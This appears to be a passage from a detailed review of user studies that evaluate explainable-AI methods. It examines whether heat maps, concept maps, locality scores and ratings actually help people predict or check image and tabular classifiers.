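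*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) randomized the order of its two kinds of explanation, which spreads the benefit of practice over both but doesn't stop people from carrying knowledge from one condition into the next. A similar problem appeared in a pilot for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Participants guessed the price of a flat, saw a model's prediction, and revised their guess. Those who could see the model's simple formula made first guesses closer to the model's price, even before seeing that price. They had probably remembered from earlier flats that the model added $350,000 per bathroom. In the full experiment, the researchers collected all the first guesses before mentioning the model.

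In a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, each participant did some forward trials with the explanation on screen and some without it. On wine trials without it, the weights group scored 72.3% and the tree group 63.9%. Neither group could see an explanation, so the 8.4-point gap presumably came from what they remembered. That makes these trials a good test of memory, but a poor baseline for how well people predict the model without an explanation.

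The safest design assigns each person to only one condition, but it needs many more people. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used this design, recruiting a new worker for each of their 280 tasks.

### Film reviews and census records

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them on two models. One model predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other predicted whether a person in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. The students took 39 tests in total and gave 2,166 answers.

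Besides LIME, the researchers tested four explanations. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. Prototype shows the most similar example from a learned set, and it comes with its own network, so participants who saw it were predicting a slightly different model. Decision boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips. Composite combines the other three with LIME. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The first two columns of figures pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data.

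| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 5 points. The results suggest that none of these methods gives a large and reliable benefit, but they are weaker evidence that any of them is useless.

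In one of the failures, the model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words too. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict the new output. The output flipped to negative, and 7 of the 13 answers given after an explanation of some kind predicted this correctly. Anchor's rule may well have been accurate, but participants needed to know what the output depended on, not just what was enough to produce it.

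### Questions about pictures

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a model that answers questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Its answers followed patterns that an observer could learn. For instance, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the dominant colour of the whole scene, even if the object wasn't in the picture.

Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with random pictures, so most of the questions made no sense for the picture. This helps stop people from relying on their own answers, because there was usually no right answer to give.

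Feedback during training made workers better at predicting the model. Workers who found out after each training picture what the model had done predicted its exact answer 51.1% of the time in the test, compared with 21.3% for workers who got no feedback. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. When workers predicted whether the model would succeed or fail, feedback raised accuracy from 62.7% to about 75.8%.

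Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well workers predicted the model. They tested a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming the answers), maps of its attention, and Grad-CAM heat maps. Some workers saw these during both training and test, some during training only, and some, who had received no feedback, during the test only. While piloting the tasks themselves, the researchers found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

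These heat maps may have added little to what people had already learned from the model's behaviour. But that can't explain why the maps also failed to help the workers who had received no feedback.

### Four heat maps and no labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies with 950 people, 50 in each. They compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to patches from training photographs. BagNet makes a heat map of the evidence for each class and outputs the class with the most evidence.

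In the simplest task, people saw one output with its explanation and said whether they thought the output was right. With Grad-CAM maps on the bird photographs, they believed most outputs whether or not they were right, accepting 72.4% of the correct ones and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

In the main task, it was harder to score well by simply accepting the explanations. People saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to pick the correct class. In the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies, they also had to pick the class the model had chosen, which is a kind of forward simulation. The table shows how often people identified the model's choice, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

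| Photographs and method | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The BagNet results are the most surprising. BagNet by definition chooses the class with the strongest heat map, and participants saw all four maps, so they only had to pick the strongest. Yet when the model was wrong about a bird, they did little better than guessing. The maps for rival species evidently look too much alike.

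Grad-CAM did better on birds, but it isn't clear that people understood the network. Kim and colleagues kept the differences in brightness between the four maps, so people could often have found the network's choice by picking the brightest map. People could also predict the network's choice without being able to identify the bird. When the network was wrong, they picked its choice 53.6% of the time and the correct species 26.4%, about chance.

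Kim and colleagues also used three formulas to score how well each Grad-CAM map falls on the labelled object, and found almost no correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the output. In the four-map task, a correlation was unlikely to appear because the maps shown scored about the same.

The studies were cheap to run, with the Grad-CAM version of the four-map task costing $70 for 50 people. At that price, a designer who used formulas to narrow the goldfinch's 2,187 candidate explanations to ten could test those ten for $700. Kim and colleagues say the larger obstacle is the time and skill needed to design the study and build its interface.

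### House prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 3,800 people in four rounds. Most participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features (floor area and bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. On ordinary flats, the predictions were the same in all four versions after rounding, so any difference in behaviour must have come from the presentation.

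In the first round, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights, although they could in principle have calculated each of its predictions exactly. This suggests that a complete and perfectly faithful explanation can contain more information than people can use.

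Being better at predicting the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary flats, people who saw the simple model and its weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the prediction. The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the weights could see the cause of this mistake, but they corrected it less than people who saw only the prediction.

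The second round, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. But in the third, with 1,000 people, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing the weights made no difference to how well they corrected it. In the fourth round, 800 people priced flats without first guessing the model's prediction, and seeing the weights again made them worse at correcting the model. This effect largely disappeared when a message pointed out that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distract people from the flat itself, and the effect of the message supports this explanation.

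### Can ratings replace these tests?

Asking people to rate an explanation is much simpler than testing their predictions, and Hase and Bansal did both. They had students answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7, then checked whether higher ratings went with correct predictions in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census records. A small link is possible, but the data don't establish one. On census records, Composite had the second-highest rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

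Comparing useful explanations with deliberately empty ones gives better evidence. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming an American state pension. After each practice problem, one group got an informative explanation, one got text that added nothing, and one got no explanation. In a test without help, the group given informative explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty text, and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. They did not find the explanations more satisfying. The study tested how well people learned a task, not how well they predicted a model, but it shows that a satisfaction survey can miss differences in learning.

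People also seem to overrate their own understanding. Participants in the *HIVE* studies rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. The supplementary material for *HIVE* quotes one participant who was surprised to have scored "not very much higher than random guessing". Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked prediction accuracy only among people whose explanations were fully correct, but in practice nobody knows in advance which explanations are fully correct.

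Automatic metrics don't match ratings well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if this mushroom had not smelled of fish, the model would have classed it as edible". It used 85 of them, from three datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 explanations on five questions, including whether they were plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score per explanation and compared it with seven common metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes and how far the altered example lies from real data.

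With all 85 explanations pooled, only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with the ratings. It measures how much closer the altered example is to real examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

Two of the datasets gave opposite results, which those six weak figures partly hide. On mushrooms, several metrics for the size of the change correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for small changes. On obesity, several metrics correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), which they read as a preference for fuller explanations. On heart disease, they found nothing significant. If these patterns are real, a designer can't rely on a metric from one dataset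 to predict even what people will like on another.

The study rules out a close match between these metrics and the pooled ratings, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was 0.5 or more. Individual raters also disagreed a good deal, and noisy ratings weaken any measured correlation. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric should show a large effect if it is to replace people.

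It is also weak evidence about understanding. If ratings are a poor guide to whether people can predict a model, a metric could fail to match the ratings and still identify the explanations that help people predict the model.

### Is prediction just another proxy?

Few people need to predict an AI system for its own sake. Most want to make better decisions with its help, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people who predict a system well do not necessarily decide well when they use it.

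One study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. Each explanation showed either four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had detected. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves; some had no AI, some saw only its recommendation, and the rest saw the recommendation with an explanation.

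People predicted the AI with 64% accuracy whether the explanations showed similar photographs or ingredients. In the decision experiment, the two kinds of explanation also gave similar results when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people who saw similar photographs made the correct decision 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. The prediction test alone would not have shown this difference.

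Preferences were no better as a guide. People who predicted the AI trusted it more when the explanations used photographs, while people who made decisions trusted it more when the explanations listed ingredients, even though those explanations left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision.

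Their prediction test may not be a fair example of what simulation can measure, though. Participants knew the true fat content of every meal, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always gave the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly on about 75% of the meals. Participants did so on only 64%, and it is unclear why, because there was no group without explanations to compare them with. The house-price experiments support the objection more strongly, since the people who were best at predicting the model clearly did understand it better but did not make better decisions.

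The usual reply is that understanding a model requires at least being able to predict what it will do with a new input, as the title *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* suggests. Baer and colleagues take a similar but more cautious view, treating prediction as evidence of understanding but not the whole of it. Some of their participants predicted accurately and then described the wrong rule. On this view, failing a well-designed simulation test counts seriously against an explanation, and passing one is a reason to test it with real decisions.

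That is a good reply if the aim is to understand the model, but less convincing if the aim is to catch its mistakes. A person making a decision can usually see the AI's output and only has to judge whether it is right. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Nobody could be expected to predict that mistake, but it is easy to spot when a row of photographs of fries appears next to a plate of churros.

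## Did the concept maps with better scores help people?

The 2017 version of the XNN paper evaluated the method only with formulas. For the 2021 journal version, Qi and colleagues added a user study in which people sorted pictures with and without the concept maps. People sorted gulls much better with the maps. This result supports the method, but it is much weaker evidence about the scores, because the study compared the XNN with one map or no map, not with sets of concept maps that scored worse.

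### Sorting gulls and cancer cells

Thirty people took part, and a follow-up added 14. They sorted photographs of four similar-looking kinds of gull, and images of four kinds of breast cancer cell, into groups. The images came with no map, with a single heat map (the study tried two kinds), or with seven concept maps from an XNN.

Qi and colleagues scored the groups by their purity, using the network's own predictions as the answer key. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the standard definition. For each group, count the images that share the group's most common label, add up these counts and divide by the number of images:

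purity = sum of each group's largest label count ÷ all images

Suppose someone sorts 20 gull photographs into four groups of five. In the first group, the network gave four of the photographs the same label. In the other groups, the largest sets with the same label have five, three and two photographs. The purity is (4 + 5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 70%. Participants can score well without knowing the name of any gull, so purity is a sensible choice for people who aren't birdwatchers.

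| What people saw | Gulls | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56% | 75% |
| Single heat map (two kinds) | 62% and 57.8% | 69.6% and 69.2% |
| Seven XNN concept maps | 72% | 79% |

On gulls, people scored 16 percentage points higher with the concept maps than with no map, and 10 points higher than with the better of the single maps. The team's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, describes the 16-point gain as a 28% improvement, which is the relative gain (72 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.29). It also mentions five types of gull, while the journal paper has four. The percentages are the same, so this is presumably a mistake and not another experiment.

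On cancer cells, the gain over no map was 4 points and not statistically significant, and people did worse with either single map than with no map. The retrospective's explanation is that the cells were too easy. The team had expected people without training in molecular biology to struggle, but after a brief learning period they did almost as well as the networks.

A purity of 75% is consistent with the task being easy. If a person and a network each label 86% of the cells correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on only about 75% of them. Even if the person learned to label every cell correctly, agreement with the network would rise only to 86%. So there may have been only about 11 points to gain on the cells, rather than 25, and a study of this size could easily miss a gain smaller than that.

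The 56% on the gulls is also hard to judge. Random sorting gives higher purity when there are few images per group. Someone who sorted ten photographs into four groups at random would average a little under 60%, while with forty photographs the average would be about 40%. Making more groups also raises purity, and as Stanford NLP points out, it reaches 100% if every item gets its own group. Comparisons between the conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided everyone sorted the same number of images into the same number of groups.

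### One map against seven

Over the 200 bird species, a single ExcitationBP map spread over the equivalent of thirteen parts, and an XNN concept map over about seven. The XNN maps, which were more local, also led to better sorting of the gulls, which might suggest that locality helps.

The number of maps also changed, which complicates the comparison. Seven maps give a person more ways than one map does to notice that two photographs resemble each other. They can also reveal the network's label. Suppose one of the seven concepts matters mostly for one of the gulls, and its map has a recognisable look whenever the network detects that gull. A participant could group those photographs by matching the maps, without learning anything about gulls or how the network combines evidence. This would count as good sorting because the participants' groups were scored against the network's labels.

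Orthogonality is a worse explanation because it can't be compared across these conditions. A single map has no other map to correlate with. Applying the formulas anyway gives a correlation table with a single entry of 1, and both orthogonality scores are a perfect 0. Fidelity can't be compared either, because a single heat map of the network's output involves no surrogate whose outputs could be checked against the network's.

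Comparing the XNN with the methods it beat in the published tables would have tested the scores. The plain network, for example, imitated the classifier as well as the XNN did, but its concepts overlapped more and spread over eleven parts. Showing people five maps from each would have kept the number of maps and the fidelity roughly constant. If people had done better with the XNN's maps, that would have shown that locality and orthogonality together predict something about people. It would not have separated the effects of the two, because the XNN scored better on both.

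The published scores also come from different XNNs than those in the user study. The published XNNs used five concepts to explain one species each, while those in the user study used seven concepts to explain all four classes at once. A concept for the goldfinch alone only has to help tell goldfinches from everything else, but a concept shared by four gulls may have to count for one and against another. Qi and colleagues wrote in the 2017 version that they explained one output at a time because it is generally difficult to use a few concepts to imitate a network that predicts many classes. We therefore can't assume that the gull XNN reaches the 99.99% fidelity published for single species. The published tables cover only birds and rooms, so they have no score for the cancer cells.

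### What people made of the five-concept maps

The same group had already shown the five-concept, one-species maps to people in a smaller study with a different aim. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five annotators to look at maps for 12 bird species, group those that seemed to show the same thing, and name the groups. The annotators could leave out any map that made no sense to them.

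The annotators saw an average of 1.2 to 2.9 of the five maps per photograph, depending on the species. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had dropped concepts that counted against the species, then kept the smallest set that supplied at least 90% of the positive score.

Even so, for most species the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Some maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background, and others were clear but had too few similar maps to form a group. Most annotators named every map in fewer than half of the photographs. The annotators tended to agree on which maps to name. The most common outcome was for all five to name a map, and the next most common was for none to.

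Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then used purity to check whether the XNN's concepts matched the ones people saw. For each XNN concept, they calculated the share of its named maps that fell into its most common human group. Averaged over the annotators, this share ranged from 37% for the common tern to 77% for the red-winged blackbird. The averages were mostly higher in the other direction, from human groups to XNN concepts, ranging from 59% to 90%. So people usually split one XNN concept into several groups. One annotator used the name "Wing and Eye" and another wrote "multiple parts captured", which may explain the maps' locality scores.

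The XNN was the most local of the methods in the bird comparison, but a sizeable minority of its maps still meant nothing to five people who had time to study them, so a good score didn't ensure that people recognised the concepts. The annotators saw only the XNN's maps, so the study doesn't show whether another method's would have been easier or harder to name. Each species had its own XNN, so the study could also have tested whether species with more local or less correlated maps had more maps named, but nobody ran that test. Twelve species would have been a small sample, but all twelve XNNs would have had the same design and number of concepts.

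People could learn something about the network from the names. By one annotator's labels, the explanation for 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs was just "eye". Someone who knows that an eye isn't enough to identify a vireo might reasonably distrust the classifier, although the annotators were not asked to predict any of its outputs.

### Sorting birds is not predicting the network

In the retrospective, the team acknowledges a problem with the gull task. They write that an explanation should help users predict the network's output, but researchers often test whether users can do the network's own job instead. People who do that job well will match an accurate network even without an explanation, like the birdwatcher with the goldfinches and canaries.

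Using the network's predictions as the answer key doesn't avoid this. If the network labels nearly every gull correctly, sorting by its predictions and sorting by species are almost the same task.

The team defends the gull task as a test of a different goal, teaching people something the network has learned. That defence is fair, and by that standard 72% against 56% is a good result. But the benefit can appear only when a task is hard enough for people to need the help. The team admits in the retrospective that such tasks are difficult to find, and it found one in the two described here.

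Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for image models. Heat maps helped more often in tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, than in tasks that focus on the image, such as naming what it shows. The benefits usually appeared only when the AI was wrong in AI-focused tasks, and only when it was right in image-focused tasks. A gain in sorting gulls is therefore a poor guide to whether the same maps would help people foresee the network's mistakes.

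The retrospective proposes separating the two abilities by testing people on a series of networks that differ in accuracy. Someone who predicts by naming the bird will do worse as the networks get less accurate, while the decline will be smaller for someone who has learned how the weaker networks go wrong. Unlike Hase and Bansal's even split of right and wrong outputs, this method doesn't require selecting the test items. However, a weak network's errors may be so irregular that no explanation could make them predictable.

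*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used a similar design. Its participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dog breeds at a time, each with a photograph, the model's predictions and a set of heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale on a five-point scale. One model was sound and the others had deliberate faults. The study varied the model, as recommended in the retrospective, but participants rated the whole model instead of predicting its next output. They could also reject a faulty model because its predictions were wrong, without using the heat maps.

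The retrospective also recommends following small studies with larger ones, as is done in drug trials. Many drugs succeed in small trials and fail in the large one, and those failures are still published. In computer science, the team writes, the publishing culture discourages papers that test an existing method on a large scale, especially if it fails, because they contain no new method. The gull result would benefit from a larger study because it came from a few dozen people and one group of birds.

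### Trust

According to the retrospective, single heat maps in many of the team's user studies increased people's trust but did not improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. The retrospective cites the XNN paper for this, but in that paper Qi and colleagues measured confidence and preference, which are related to trust but not the same, and performance at sorting, which the retrospective warns against confusing with prediction. The sorting results were also mixed. On cancer cells, people sorted 5 to 6 points worse with a single map than without one, which fits the claim, but on gulls single maps helped slightly. The team's later study of structured attention graphs better supports the part about prediction, because people in that study did predict the network's output, and ordinary heat maps brought no significant benefit.

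Müller also reports that heat maps often increased people's trust in the AI without improving what people and AI achieved together. But heat maps don't always increase trust. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes a randomized trial in which people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions made people more accurate. Adding heat maps didn't significantly change their accuracy or trust, whether the maps came from an accurate model or an inaccurate one, or were random patterns unrelated to the photograph.

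## Do people understand more when a heat map is local?

The gull study changed both the number of maps and their locality, so it can't show whether locality helps. Experiments on single heat maps are better evidence, but researchers use "local" and similar words for three different properties.

A heat map can be local in three senses. Compactness means that the map highlights little of the picture, wherever the highlight falls. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for describing heat-map methods, calls this "minimality" and warns that a map with hundreds of important features may take too long to read and hide the signal in noise. Part locality, which Qi and colleagues' entropy score measures, means that the map keeps to one labelled part, such as the forehead. Localisation means that the map lands on the object named by the label, usually inside a box that a person has drawn around it.

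A map can have one of these properties without the others. A bright spot on the goldfinch's twig is compact but badly localised. A map that covers the whole bird is well localised, but it is not compact or limited to one part.

### Scoring a map against a box

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its brightest point is inside the box and a miss if it isn't, and a method's score is its share of hits. The energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of one point:

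energy score = brightness inside the box ÷ total brightness

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher picks a brightness threshold, treats everything above it as highlighted, and calculates

IoU = area both highlighted and in the box ÷ area highlighted or in the box

Suppose we divide a goldfinch photograph into 100 squares, and the box around the bird covers 30 of them. The table scores four possible maps. Three have uniform brightness across their highlighted area, and the fourth, the blob, has its brightest point inside the box.

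| Map | Pointing game | Energy score | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead only (2 squares) | Hit | 100% | 2 ÷ 30 = 0.07 |
| Blob (20 squares, 15 in the box) | Hit | 75% | 15 ÷ 35 = 0.43 |
| Whole box (30 squares) | Hit | 100% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
| Twig only (5 squares, none in the box) | Miss | 0% | 0 ÷ 35 = 0 |

The forehead map has a perfect entropy score of 0 but an IoU close to the worst possible, while the map of the whole box has a perfect IoU but a very poor entropy score. Both scores are supposed to measure how well a map is confined to the right area, yet a designer who selected maps by one score would reject maps that do well on the other.

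### Concept models still use these scores

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on a model that links images and text. They measured locality by how much the concept maps overlapped with parts that people had outlined, using intersection over union (IoU). For a photograph with a labelled wing, they compared the wing's outline with every concept map and kept the best match. On one of their two datasets, CFM averaged an IoU of 44.5%, compared with 34.6% for the better of two other methods.

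Keeping the best match makes a high score easier to get, because any one of thousands of concepts can match the wing in one photograph and a different one can match it in the next. A companion score, consistency, requires the same concept to match a given part in every photograph, and CFM's overlap falls to 13.1% on that score. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because someone trying to learn what a concept means needs it to stay the same from one picture to the next.

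Wittenmayer and colleagues call the scores based on labelled parts a proxy for interpretability, and they also collected human ratings. Five annotators per concept looked at the five images that activated it most and rated how consistent the highlighted regions were. They rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. This supports the claim that CFM's concepts are recognisable, but the annotators rated only CFM's concepts, so we can't tell whether competing methods, which had lower locality, would have received lower ratings. The annotators also did not predict the model's behaviour.

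*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built locality into the training of a classifier that predicts named concepts before it predicts a class. It added an entropy term to the loss to make the concept maps sparser. It also introduced a score, Compact IoU, because maps that highlight a large region can inflate ordinary IoU. Compact IoU divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone, so the forehead map in the table would score 1 instead of 0.07.

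Which method scores best on locality depends on the formula. For concept maps, SL-CBM scored 44.6% on the new Compact IoU measure and its closest rival 39.3%, but the rival was slightly ahead on ordinary IoU, with 17.1% to 16.2%. The paper says that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods in locality, but for concepts this is true only on Compact IoU. The paper mentions only a "potential to enhance human understanding" when it comes to people.

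### Do networks decide locally?

A local explanation can be faithful only if the network relies on a small part of the picture. The Oregon State group calls this the locality assumption. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tested it in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 everyday categories.

The method divides each photograph into a grid of 49 squares and looks for small sets that are enough for the network to recognise the picture. It starts from the squares that a heat map marks as most important. It blacks out the rest of the photograph, runs the network, and adds one square at a time, keeping the combinations that give the highest confidence (up to 15 in the widest search). It stops when confidence in the original label reaches 90% of what it was for the whole photograph. The resulting set is a "minimal sufficient explanation"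 if no smaller set inside it also reaches that threshold.

About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, which is a fifth of the picture. The group's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, concludes that the locality assumption holds for most images. (It gives the number of images as 5,000, while the original paper says 50,000.)

This is good evidence that networks often need only a small area, but it doesn't quite establish that they decide locally. The ten squares don't have to touch, so a sufficient set could combine pieces of the head, the tail and the twig. Even if a set is enough on its own, the network may have relied on something else when it had the whole photograph. A mostly black picture is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it unusually.

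The search also found more than one sufficient set for about 30% of the images when two sets could share at most one square, and for about 18% when they could share none. The paper also reports averages of about five sets per image with sharing and two without, but these are hard to reconcile with its percentages, which imply that most images had only one. The percentages are safer to rely on, and they are high enough to be a problem for explaining an image with a single heat map.

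### Several explanations for one picture

In one example from Shitole and colleagues, the network labels a photograph a goldfinch, and any one of three different regions is enough for a confident prediction. Suppose one region is the head and another is the wing. A heat map confined to the head would be well localised and would show a region the network can use. But a person who saw only that map would wrongly expect the network to fail if someone covered the head, because they wouldn't know that the wing is also enough.

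A map that highlighted both regions would score worse on compactness and part locality. The viewer still couldn't tell whether the network needs both the head and the wing or whether either one is enough, because heat maps can't show the difference.

Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph, which starts with up to three image regions that are each sufficient for the network's classification and overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows copies with one square removed, labelled with the network's confidence given what remains. The process repeats until the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence means that the removed square mattered in that combination.

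To test the graphs, they recruited 60 engineering students and gave each one ten photographs. Each student saw two partly hidden versions of each photograph and predicted which version the network would give the original label with more confidence. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Twenty students got the graphs, twenty got Grad-CAM maps, and twenty got maps from I-GOS, a heat-map method from the same research group.

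Students averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 5. The retrospective reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while both kinds of heat map lowered it slightly but not significantly. It suggests that the single maps may have made people focus on one explanation and overlook the others. The graphs also made students' confidence more useful, since they were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, whereas with the heat maps they were about equally sure of both.

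The comparison favours the graphs in two ways. First, the retrospective describes the test as using images with multiple explanations, where a single map should do worst. Second, the graphs list the network's confidence for many partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the question was about two more such versions. Students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it, so they may have been looking up the most similar version in the graph more than forming a general idea of the network.

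Scores depended heavily on how the graph was presented. With an earlier version that lacked interactive highlighting, accuracy reached only 66%, and people spent much of their time matching squares by eye. In a follow-up with 40 new students, removing either the highlighting or the graph structure lowered scores significantly. People still scored higher with the version without highlighting than with either heat map, so the highlighting wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

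For roughly three images in ten, a parameter search that scores explanations by how compact a single map is would favour one that leaves out a way the network can reach the same answer. This is a problem with the score rather than with locality, because each region in the graph is small.

### Do better-localised maps make people more accurate?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared localisation scores directly with human performance. Their participants saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. This task measures how well a person and a network do together, not whether the person can predict the network's output.

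The main study used 320 members of the public. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw either the classifier's confidence score alone or the score with one of four explanations. Two were heat maps of the classifier, made by Grad-CAM and by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area that raises the label's score the most. The third was a map from a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. The fourth consisted of the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

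| What people saw with the label | Everyday images | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map of the object that stands out | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, similar photographs helped most, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. The map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown similar photographs scored 76.7% and those shown Grad-CAM scored 68.0%. Müller's review likewise found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heat maps.

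The dog results depend on the mix of images, so they may not mean that explanations fail in general. The network had labelled a third of the images correctly, a third were its ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. If people saw the three kinds equally often, anyone who answered "wrong" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any of the dog groups. Explanations tended to make people accept the label, which lowers their scores when most labels are wrong.

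Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. On dogs, people shown similar photographs then did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the network alone using a confidence cut-off, and people with heat maps did worse than the network alone. On everyday images, people with heat maps beat the network by 6 to 8 points, but people who saw only the confidence score beat it by 4.

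To test the metrics, they took the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps for 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. They scored every map with the pointing game, IoU, and a stricter version of IoU that counts a map as correct only if a box around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. They then correlated the scores with people's accuracy on the same photographs. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

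Even the highest of these, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation in *HIVE*, although they compared localisation with people's confidence in the output. Nguyen and colleagues' low figures are less decisive than they look, because some photographs had answers from as few as two people per explanation, and accuracy figures that noisy would hide a modest correlation. The network had also labelled all these photographs correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". The test therefore shows that well-localised maps don't do much to make people accept correct labels, but not whether they help people catch mistakes, which is the more important use.

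### Three heat maps, three rankings

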